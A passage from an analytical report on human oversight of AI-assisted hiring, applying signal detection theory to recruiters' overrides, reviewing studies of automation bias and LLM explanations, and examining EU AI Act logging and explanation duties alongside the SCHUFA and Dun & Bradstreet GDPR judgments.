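A group may override fewer wrong rejections because its members are worse at telling wrong rejections from right ones, or because they are less willing to override anything. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied it to human oversight in 2024.

The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong rejections that the recruiters override. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right rejections that they override. From these come two measures, sensitivity (*d′*, pronounced "d-prime") and the criterion (*c*):

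$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for a share of 50%, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones.

In the model behind the formulas, each rejection gives the recruiter a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong with it. Wrong rejections give a stronger impression on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap. *d′* is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and is 0 if she cannot tell wrong rejections from correct ones at all. She overrides a rejection when her impression is stronger than some threshold, and *c* describes where that threshold lies. When *c* is 0, the threshold is halfway between the two averages. The higher *c* is, the stronger her impression must be before she overrides.

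| | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 12/20 = 60% | 8/80 = 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With the explanation | 6/20 = 30% | 2/80 = 2.5% | −0.52 + 1.96 = 1.44 | 1.24 |

The two groups were about equally good at telling wrong rejections from right ones. The explanation mainly made the recruiters more reluctant to override rejections. The group that saw it wrongly rejected six more suitable people and invited six fewer unsuitable ones. Whether that is bad depends on how serious each mistake is. A wasted interview takes perhaps an hour of the employer's time, while a wrong rejection may deprive the applicant of the job.

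The employer can also use this distinction to decide what to change. If *d′* is low, the recruiters need better information about each case, or more knowledge of the job. If *c* is too high, they may already notice many of the errors but need a reason to act on them.

### How much 20 planted errors can show

With only twenty planted errors, the 95% confidence intervals for the hit rate overlap, running from 39% to 78% without the explanation and from 15% to 52% with it. Even if the explanation had no effect, a gap at least as large as 12 against 6 would occur by chance about 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 30%, the employer would need about 42 planted errors per group. For a difference between 60% and 50%, it would need nearly 400 per group.

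The intervals for *d′* are also wide, from about 0.9 to 2.2 without the explanation and from 0.6 to 2.3 with it, so the explanation may have helped or harmed discernment a good deal without the test showing it. The evidence for a change in willingness is stronger because it draws on all 100 cases. One group overrode 20 rejections and the other 8, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. All these figures assume the decisions are independent. If each group has only three members, one unusually cautious recruiter could account for the whole difference, so the employer should also look at each person's results.

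A harder problem is that, with the planted errors, one rejection in five is wrong in the test, compared with one in 18 in the system's normal output. If the group without the explanation reviewed all 720 rejections with the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would override 24 wrong ones and 68 right ones. Only about one override in four would be justified, compared with three in five during the test. A recruiter who often finds on a second look that the system was right may well become more reluctant to override. If her *c* rose from 0.51 to 1.24 while her *d′* stayed at 1.53, she would catch about 13 of the 40 wrong rejections instead of 24.

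The employer can avoid this by testing at the real rate, with 20 wrong rejections among 360. At five minutes per case, that takes each group 30 hours instead of a little over eight. The employer can also tell the recruiters that some cases will be tests, then spread those cases over several weeks of ordinary work so that the recruiters don't behave as they would in an exam. A short test with many planted errors is still useful, but recruiters will probably catch a smaller share of errors in daily work.

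### Overseers in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times. The hiring professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had done well at adding up numbers, and the bankers earned more if the applicant they chose had repaid more money in a game.

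One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 had recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The remaining 477 had recommendations from a "generic" model that used both. It favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. Everyone with a model also saw LIME explanations, shown as plus and minus signs next to each characteristic.

The researchers told participants using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice just as often as the others followed the fair model's. Without a model, participants favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the nationality bias. The generic model led participants to discriminate against women and Italians.

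The participants did not follow either model closely. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is more accurate, rather than to automation bias. The participants often overrode the models, but they did not single out the discriminatory advice, so that advice still influenced whom they chose. This resembles a low *c* with a *d′* near zero, but nobody can calculate either figure because the study did not label individual recommendations as right or wrong.

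EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. That seems fair for oversight of this kind, where people saw a few characteristics of each applicant and got no feedback on their choices. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and they tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment doesn't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who had a model saw them.

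### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) varied whether clinicians saw explanations in a study of medical diagnosis. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a summary on a US government patient safety website, clinicians at hospitals in 13 states each saw six AI predictions, and the researchers included explanations at random. Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

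Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. With a biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The biased model's explanations highlighted information that plainly had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

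These explanations gave the clinicians a visible sign that something was wrong, but their accuracy still did not recover. An employer that shows recruiters an accurate explanation such as "main factor: gap in CV" therefore cannot assume that they will notice the problem. A test also needs to include wrong outputs, because if Jabbour and colleagues had tested only the ordinary model, its explanations would have looked harmless or even helpful.

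Explanations may add little even when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons also worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice could account for some of the gain. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias, which is a reason for caution about the whole field.

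### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Many older studies found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would have improved their results. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all its answers.

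Bansal's team therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve on showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, with little net change. The invented hiring test has the same pattern, with a higher *c* and about the same *d′*.

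Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this result depends on how much work it takes to check an explanation. If reading it takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the AI's answer. In Bansal's logic questions, following a written argument is about as hard as solving the problem. Their argument implies that people will check more often when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking easy.

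In a series of experiments, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations did not affect over-reliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong answer. In hard mazes, explanations reduced it, especially when they were easier to understand. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money.

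The two papers' findings are more consistent than their titles suggest. Bansal's participants had little to gain from the explanations, while a path drawn through a hard maze lets someone check the route to the exit without searching for it. For hiring, what matters most is whether the explanation makes the recommendation easier to check. A link from "little experience with budgets" to the relevant lines of the application does this better than a paragraph of reasons, although the recruiter still has to decide how much budget experience matters.

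Over-reliance can fall without judgement improving. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study of "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they see the AI's explanation, for example by making them wait. People accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. An employer that measured only missed errors would consider this a success, even if its recruiters had just become more suspicious of everything.

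### People reading a language model's reasoning

Newer experiments use text from language models, which is closer to what the recruiter sees. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but mostly could not solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five conditions had 25 participants.

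Palod and colleagues report how often people accepted correct and wrong answers. The last two columns show *d′* and *c* calculated from those rates, counting the rejection of a wrong answer as a hit.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
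| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The full chain of thought has the highest *d′*. It raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. It also made people more willing to accept answers in general, as the higher *c* shows, and so did the one-sided explanation. Arguments for and against raised *d′* nearly as much as the full chain of thought did, without that side effect.

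Even these differences are uncertain. With about 100 correct and 100 wrong answers judged in each condition, chance could shift the difference in *d′* between two conditions by about 0.5 either way, more than any gap in the table. The safest conclusion is that people were poor at this task in every condition, since the best *d′* is little more than a third of what the recruiters achieve in the invented test. The study still weakly supports Sarkar's suggestion that a system should argue both for and against its answer, because this produced the fewest accepted errors. Making that change would also take almost no effort.

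People were poor judges of how useful an explanation was. They rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time, more often than any other kind, and the full chains of thought 56.5% of the time. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, although only half of all answers were correct. A provider that asks recruiters whether they like the explanations may therefore be measuring how persuasive the explanations are.

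Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar gap between preference and performance. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats and planted one error in some of the texts, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people then looked for errors. Three of the formats illustrate the results:

| Format | Preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct text |
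|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors. The false-alarm figures are uncertain because each person saw each format only once in this task, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is about 2 people versus 5. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% in finding errors is harder to dismiss. Putting a tidy plan above the reasons may therefore please recruiters without helping them find errors.

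The texts in this experiment had only about four steps. Real chains of thought can be much longer, and in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing them complained of overload and repetition. They also lost track when the model corrected itself or jumped between ideas. Some checked the plan first and others the key assumptions, so two recruiters who read the same text may check different things. Finding a false step also doesn't show that the recommendation is wrong, since the step may not have influenced it.

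Tone is also worth testing. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) varies both the correctness and the tone of chains of thought to find out whether people's trust depends on the reasoning or on how confident it sounds. The provider in the hiring case could vary tone by showing one group "clearly lacks budget experience" and another "may lack budget experience" for the same applicants.

### What awareness of automation bias can achieve

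Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning about this bias mainly affects *c*. It can make a recruiter more willing to override the system, but it is unlikely to raise *d′* because it contains no information about which rejections are wrong.

That could still be useful. If a warning brought *c* back from 1.24 to 0.51 in the group with the explanation, and *d′* stayed at 1.44, the group would catch about 12 of the 20 wrong rejections instead of 6, and override about 9 right ones instead of 2. Nobody knows whether a warning would have this effect, or how long it would last. The Joint Research Centre's experiment is not encouraging, because participants who received a fairly specific warning about the generic model still followed that model as often as others followed the fair one, although the warning was about the model's bias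 and not the participants' own.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for placing the duty on the provider, since the bias occurs at the deployer and partly depends on things only the deployer controls, such as training and workload. They add that a provider may try to meet the duty with just a sentence about automation bias in the manual, and that the Act ignores other biases, including algorithm aversion, which the Joint Research Centre found.

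They argue that the law still requires more than a notice. Article 14(1) requires oversight to be "effective", which they take to mean that providers must check whether their measures work and take proportionate steps to reduce the bias itself. They also read a matching duty for deployers into Article 26(2), because an overseer can hardly have the necessary competence and training without knowing about a risk that the Act names. The first argument is persuasive given the law's purpose. But the legislator wrote "remain aware" and could easily have written "reduce", so a court may not go as far.

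Proving a violation would be difficult even on the stricter reading. One wrongly confirmed rejection does not prove automation bias, because the recruiter may have read the application carefully and agreed. Only a pattern of decisions would show that she relies on the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias or how many seconds they spent on each decision.

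Experts also need to know what the right decision would have been. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's standard, but the employer may look at the seven selected applications and find nothing wrong. A court applying discrimination law might use a different test. Planted errors work best where experienced people agree on the answer. To test whether overseers catch unfair outputs, the employer has to decide beforehand what they should catch.

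Overseers may also override too often. A provider worried about liability may cover its screen with warnings so that overseers override more. This would make the provider look careful, but the employer would pay for the extra interviews. In other uses, such as lending, a needless override could harm the person concerned. A warning that lowers *c* without raising *d′* reduces missed errors but increases needless overrides, and only a test that counts both will show by how much.

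### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether someone has told the overseer about her tendency to trust AI too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time, and the test would measure whether they detect and correct its errors.

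Checklists are cheap, and every company can understand them. But a checklist would give the two groups in the invented test identical marks, because they have the same training, authority and button, even though one group misses 14 of 20 wrong rejections. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

Tests require people who know how to design experiments, which a small employer may not have, and results from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests. Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system. They suggest that standards should at least refer to current research on how people work with AI. The draft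 European standard's clause on automation bias would be the obvious place for this.

Others would go further. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* accepts that oversight sometimes works, as when British child welfare experts corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Walter (2023), in a policy brief, wants to use human overseers only where someone has proven that they prevent harm in the case at hand. This goes too far as a general rule, because a recruiter who catches a third of the wrong rejections is better than no overseer, provided that nobody relies on her to catch the rest. However, In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that overseers can also introduce errors into correct outputs, so someone still needs to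 check that having an overseer is better than having none.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by running a test where a checklist leaves doubts. For a system like the one in the hiring case, sharing the work between the provider and employers would also reduce the burden on each. Because the provider sells the same system to many employers, it can run one large experiment, with and without the explanation, and publish the hit and false-alarm rates in its instructions. Each employer can then give its own recruiters a small set of the provider's known errors and check that their results are not much worse than the published ones. Both should repeat their tests when the model, the prompt or the screen changes.

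The employer should set pass marks for both hits and false alarms before it sees the results, and take the confidence interval into account. A group that catches 12 of 20 planted errors has shown only that it probably catches at least 39% of such errors. If that is too low, the employer can remove the explanation, change what the screen shows, or have recruiters judge each application before they see the recommendation, and then test again. If nothing helps, the employer can decide not to use the system for these decisions.

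## The records and explanations the law requires

A rejected applicant may want to know why the employer turned her down, and an inspector may want to know why the provider set the threshold at 60. Neither can learn this from tests of overseers, which measure how many wrong rejections overseers catch on average. For such questions, EU law requires documents and explanations that do not depend on what the model writes about itself. The provider must document how the system works in general. The system must be able to keep an event log, an automatic record of what it did and when. The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect.

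### The provider's technical documentation

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, this documentation must show that the system complies with the Act and give authorities the information they need to check that it does.

Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(b) comes closest to covering a system's reasons. It requires the provider to describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, what the system is designed to optimise for, the relevance of the different parameters, and any trade-offs made to comply. Other points cover the training data, the test results and changes over the system's lifetime.

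In the invented hiring case, the file would state that the system predicts the judgement of two experienced recruiters, and it would include the prompt. It would also explain why the provider chose a language model over the scorecard, and why it set the threshold at 60, which wrongly rejected 40 suitable applicants, when a lower one would have wrongly rejected 20. The people who built the system know all of this and can record it without any explanation from the model.

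"The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to document. With a scorecard, the provider can copy the four lines and their points into the file. A language model has billions of internal parameters, and an inspector would learn nothing from a list of them. The sensible reading is that the provider should describe how much each feature of an application matters, which it can measure by changing the features and counting how many recommendations change. Asking the model how it assesses applications and pasting in the answer would be much quicker, but the provider would need evidence that the answer is faithful, because it is a self-explanation too.

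A provider that builds on another company's model also depends on what that company discloses. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. The written agreement puts the provider in a stronger position than if it had only the general documentation it would otherwise receive, but the supplier can only disclose what it knows about its own model.

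Small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide the same elements in a simplified way, on a form the Commission must create.

This file is for authorities and, where the Act requires an outside assessment, certification bodies. Providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so the file may go unread outside the company unless an authority requests it. The employer receives the instructions for use under Article 13, but the applicant receives neither the file nor the instructions. Reading the file would not tell her why the system recommended rejecting her application, because it describes only how the system treats applications in general.

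### The event log

The Act prescribes little about logs, as the European Commission's *Article 12* page shows. A high-risk system must "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

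The Act does not specify which data serve these purposes. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide for engineers also notes this and suggests measures such as recording the inputs that led to unwanted behaviour and checking whether the data drift away from what the system was built for. All three purposes concern the system's safety and performance, and none is to let an applicant find out why she was rejected.

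The log of the invented hiring system might contain these entries for one applicant:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Application 417 submitted to model version 3.2 with prompt version 9 |
| 14:02:15 | Output: "reject", score 41 |
| 14:02:43 | User 7 confirms the rejection |

This is more than Article 12 clearly requires, and it is useful. The recruiter confirmed the rejection 28 seconds after the output appeared, so she probably didn't read the whole application. But the log doesn't show whether the gap in the CV determined the output, or what the recruiter was thinking when she agreed. If the provider added the model's paragraph of reasons to the log, an inspector would have a record of its wording at 14:02:15 but no more reason to believe it.

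For remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person in camera footage, Article 12(3) does prescribe a minimum. The log must include:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time;
- the reference database against which the system checked the input;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

The last item supports the rule that two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. It lets an inspector check that two people did so and question them, but it doesn't require either of them to record why the faces seemed to match. In hiring, the Act does not even require the log to name the recruiter.

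### How long the logs last

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

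The phrase "under their control" matters when software runs in the cloud. If the hiring system's log sits on the provider's servers and the employer can't download it, probably only the provider has to keep it. A third company may operate the language model and hold its own record of each prompt and reply. If neither the provider nor the employer controls that record, neither article clearly requires anyone to keep it. An employer that expects to need that record should arrange access in the contract.

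Six months can also be shorter than the time an applicant has to complain. Under Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, she normally has two months from receiving the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination, so the log would still exist. In France, she has five years from the time the discrimination comes to light. An employer that keeps logs only for the minimum period will have deleted the entries for her application before those five years end. The provider must keep its general documentation for ten years under Article 18, but that documentation describes how the system works and doesn't record how it handled her application.

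But the log contains personal data, so data protection law requires an employer to have a reason for keeping all of it for five years. A possible legal claim can be such a reason, for as long as the claim remains possible.

### Two draft standards on logging

Two standards in preparation could make Article 12 more specific. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems. The related European standard, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* (2026), is a draft by a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard provides the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so that a company that follows the European standard can benefit from the presumption of conformity.

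On 5 June 2026, Smith reported that neither standard was finished, with the international text in final draft and the European one out for public enquiry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page still lists the European adoption of the international standard under "FprEN", the prefix for a final draft. A catalogue entry gives its publication date as 14 June 2027, less than six months before Article 12 starts to apply to hiring systems.

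Under the 2025 draft of the international standard, which appears in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log may contain inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and notes that people add by hand. One example of an entry is a "user override event". In the hiring case, this would be the recruiter inviting an applicant whom the system would reject. The draft includes human oversight as one of three kinds of trigger for logging, along with ordinary operation and automatic monitoring. A provider following the draft could log every override with a note of the recruiter's reasons.

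But most of these contents are optional. Under the draft, the organisation decides which events to log, mainly on the basis of risk, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. The draft requires links between related entries only where they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A provider that does not regard an unexplained rejection as a risk could therefore leave out information that would help explain it, as long as it justifies that choice in writing. According to the draft, developers also often learn which events matter only after the system is running.

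The European draft of May 2026 follows Article 12 more closely. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on events that point to a risk, events that suggest a substantial modification, events for monitoring after sale, and events that help the deployer. Another clause requires organisations to keep reassessing which events they log. Remote biometric identification has its own clause, part of which covers the people involved in the review. No heading mentions the reasons for an output or a decision. A requirement on reasons could still fall under one of the general headings, but that would be surprising in a standard meant to give effect to Article 12.

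### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the one provision of the Act that entitles a person to an explanation of a decision about her. She can require it from the deployer if several conditions are met:

1. The deployer has taken a decision about her on the basis of the output of a high-risk system.
2. The system is listed in Annex III, but not under point 2, which covers critical infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic.
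3. The decision has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way.
4. She considers that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

A rejected applicant should easily meet the last two conditions. Losing the chance of a job is a significant effect, and the fourth condition depends on her own view of the impact, so she does not have to prove discrimination before she can ask about it. She must know that the employer used such a system, so Article 26(11), as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

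An employer is more likely to dispute the first condition. It might argue that the recruiter based the decision on the application and only glanced at the recommendation. Recital 171 supports this argument a little, because it describes decisions based "mainly" on the output. But the article omits that word, and a recital can't narrow an article. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) also reads the article as covering decisions that are not fully automated. If the system played no part in the decision, the employer could say so, which would answer half of her question.

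Article 86 requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the employer's decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It does not expressly require an explanation of how the model arrived at its output, and whether one is needed depends on what the recruiter did.

Suppose that in the invented case the recruiter read the application and rejected it because the post requires two years of responsibility for a budget and the CV shows none. The employer can explain this without knowing how the model works internally. It would write that the system scored the application at 41, that a recommendation to interview required 60, and that a recruiter then read the application and rejected it for the reason given. If the recruiter simply clicked "confirm", the output was the main element of the decision. The employer then has to explain the output, and it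 has only the model's paragraph to work from. A letter that repeats "little experience with budgets" would be clear, but it would be false if the gap in the CV determined the output, and it is hard to see how a false explanation could be meaningful. It could also lead the applicant to gain budget experience that would not have helped her.

Paragraph 2 of Article 86 excludes uses for which EU or national law makes exceptions or restrictions. Under paragraph 3, the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. It sets no deadline or particular form for the employer's answer. Evans and colleagues report fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the provisions they discuss. Article 99(4), which sets this maximum, lists Article 26 but not Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation seems to be left to national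 law.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

People can rely on Article 86 from 2 August 2026, according to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). The Digital Omnibus did not expressly change this date. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113, which postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since August 2026, more than a year before the duties on human oversight start to apply.

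This may not help an applicant much today. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1, which has been postponed. Article 111(2) also exempts older systems, which for now include every hiring system in use.

An applicant could answer that the list in Annex III can be understood without Section 1. She could add that the legislator postponed the other duties because standards and authorities were late, and that an employer needs neither to explain its own decision. This is a reasonable argument from the law's purpose, but the wording of Article 111(2) is against it. For now, she is better off relying on data protection law.

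### When a recommendation counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the use of personal data in the EU. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, which in the hiring case is normally the employer.

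The Court of Justice's judgment of 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) made it less certain that an employer falls outside Article 22 when its recruiter takes every decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates a score that predicts whether a person will repay, and passes it to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but refused to name the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

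The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

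By the same logic, a system's "reject" could count as the decision if the recruiter usually follows it. The hiring case differs in that the employer uses the system itself instead of buying scores from an independent agency, but data protection authorities apply a similar test within a single organisation. In Evans and colleagues' summary of that test, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

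The recruiter's rate of agreement with the system does not settle whether she read the applications. In the invented test, 680 of the 720 rejections were right, so a recruiter who read every application and made no mistakes would confirm 94% of the rejections, close to the 100% for a recruiter who confirmed them all unread. A court would need evidence of how she worked, such as the 28 seconds in the log or her own notes, to tell the two apart.

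A deployer that has only the model's self-explanation gains nothing from it here, because the explanation adds no human judgement to the decision and may weaken the recruiter's own. In the invented experiment, recruiters who saw the explanation overrode 8 of every 100 rejections, and those who did not see it overrode 20. An employer that shows its recruiters persuasive reasons may therefore be moving closer to a decision that Article 22 prohibits. If the prohibition applied, the employer would need one of the three exceptions, and explaining the decision to the applicant would not replace them. Consent, one of the three, is a weak basis in recruitment because an applicant can hardly refuse it freely.

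### What "meaningful information" means

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice considered what a controller must disclose about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found CK not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not sufficiently explaining the logic behind the check, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling considered that the company had already disclosed enough. CK challenged this, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose.

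The Court held that the person may require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The controller must explain the processing even if it is complex. The Court reasoned that without an explanation, a person cannot effectively contest an automated decision or give her own view of it, as Article 22(3) entitles her to do.

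Trade secrets alone don't justify a refusal. A controller that relies on them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general rule against access to trade secrets. Evans and colleagues note that many questions remain about how this will work. The employer in the hiring case can't refuse simply because the prompt belongs to its supplier, so it should obtain access to the prompt by contract before a dispute arises.

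The Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually" applied to the data. An employer that has only the model's explanation of itself can see principles that would fit the result, but has no evidence that they produced it. If the employer sends that explanation to the applicant, it makes a claim about its own processing that it cannot support. It has good reason to doubt the claim if tests have already shown that names change recommendations and the explanations never mention names.

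In the same judgment, the Court suggested that for profiling of this kind it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the employer can test. In the invented case, it could rerun the application ten times with the two-year gap removed and report that the system recommended an interview in nine of the runs. It could then add five years of budget experience to the original application and report that the system still recommended rejection every time. The applicant would learn more from these two results than from the model's paragraph, and the employer could prove them.

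This solution is harder to apply to a CV than to a credit score. A credit score has relatively few inputs to change, while a CV can be changed in countless ways and the employer may not try the one that mattered. The employer should therefore also state which parts of the application the system used, which criteria the prompt contained and what the threshold was. A rerun also needs the same application, model version and prompt. If the provider has replaced the model by the time the applicant asks, the employer would be testing a different system from the one that rejected her.

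Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, read the GDPR more cautiously than the Court's judgment suggests, as mainly giving people rights to information without a substantive right to a detailed explanation. They also note that automated systems rely on correlations, so an accurate explanation may still leave a person puzzled. In one example, owning a dog was correlated with lower creditworthiness. The applicant in the hiring case might similarly learn that her CV gap mattered without learning why it should. That would still help her, because a criterion nobody can justify is easier to contest, especially if the gap was parental leave.

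Neither judgment prohibits models that nobody can read. Evans and colleagues, who are lawyers, think organisations do not necessarily have to choose a fully interpretable model, but cannot meet their duties if they cannot explain how a decision came about or if they simply rely on the seller's claims about performance. In their medical example, a system classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. These patients had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers discovered the error because the model consisted of rules they could read. With a language model, an employer has to find such errors by testing.

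### How the two rights fit together

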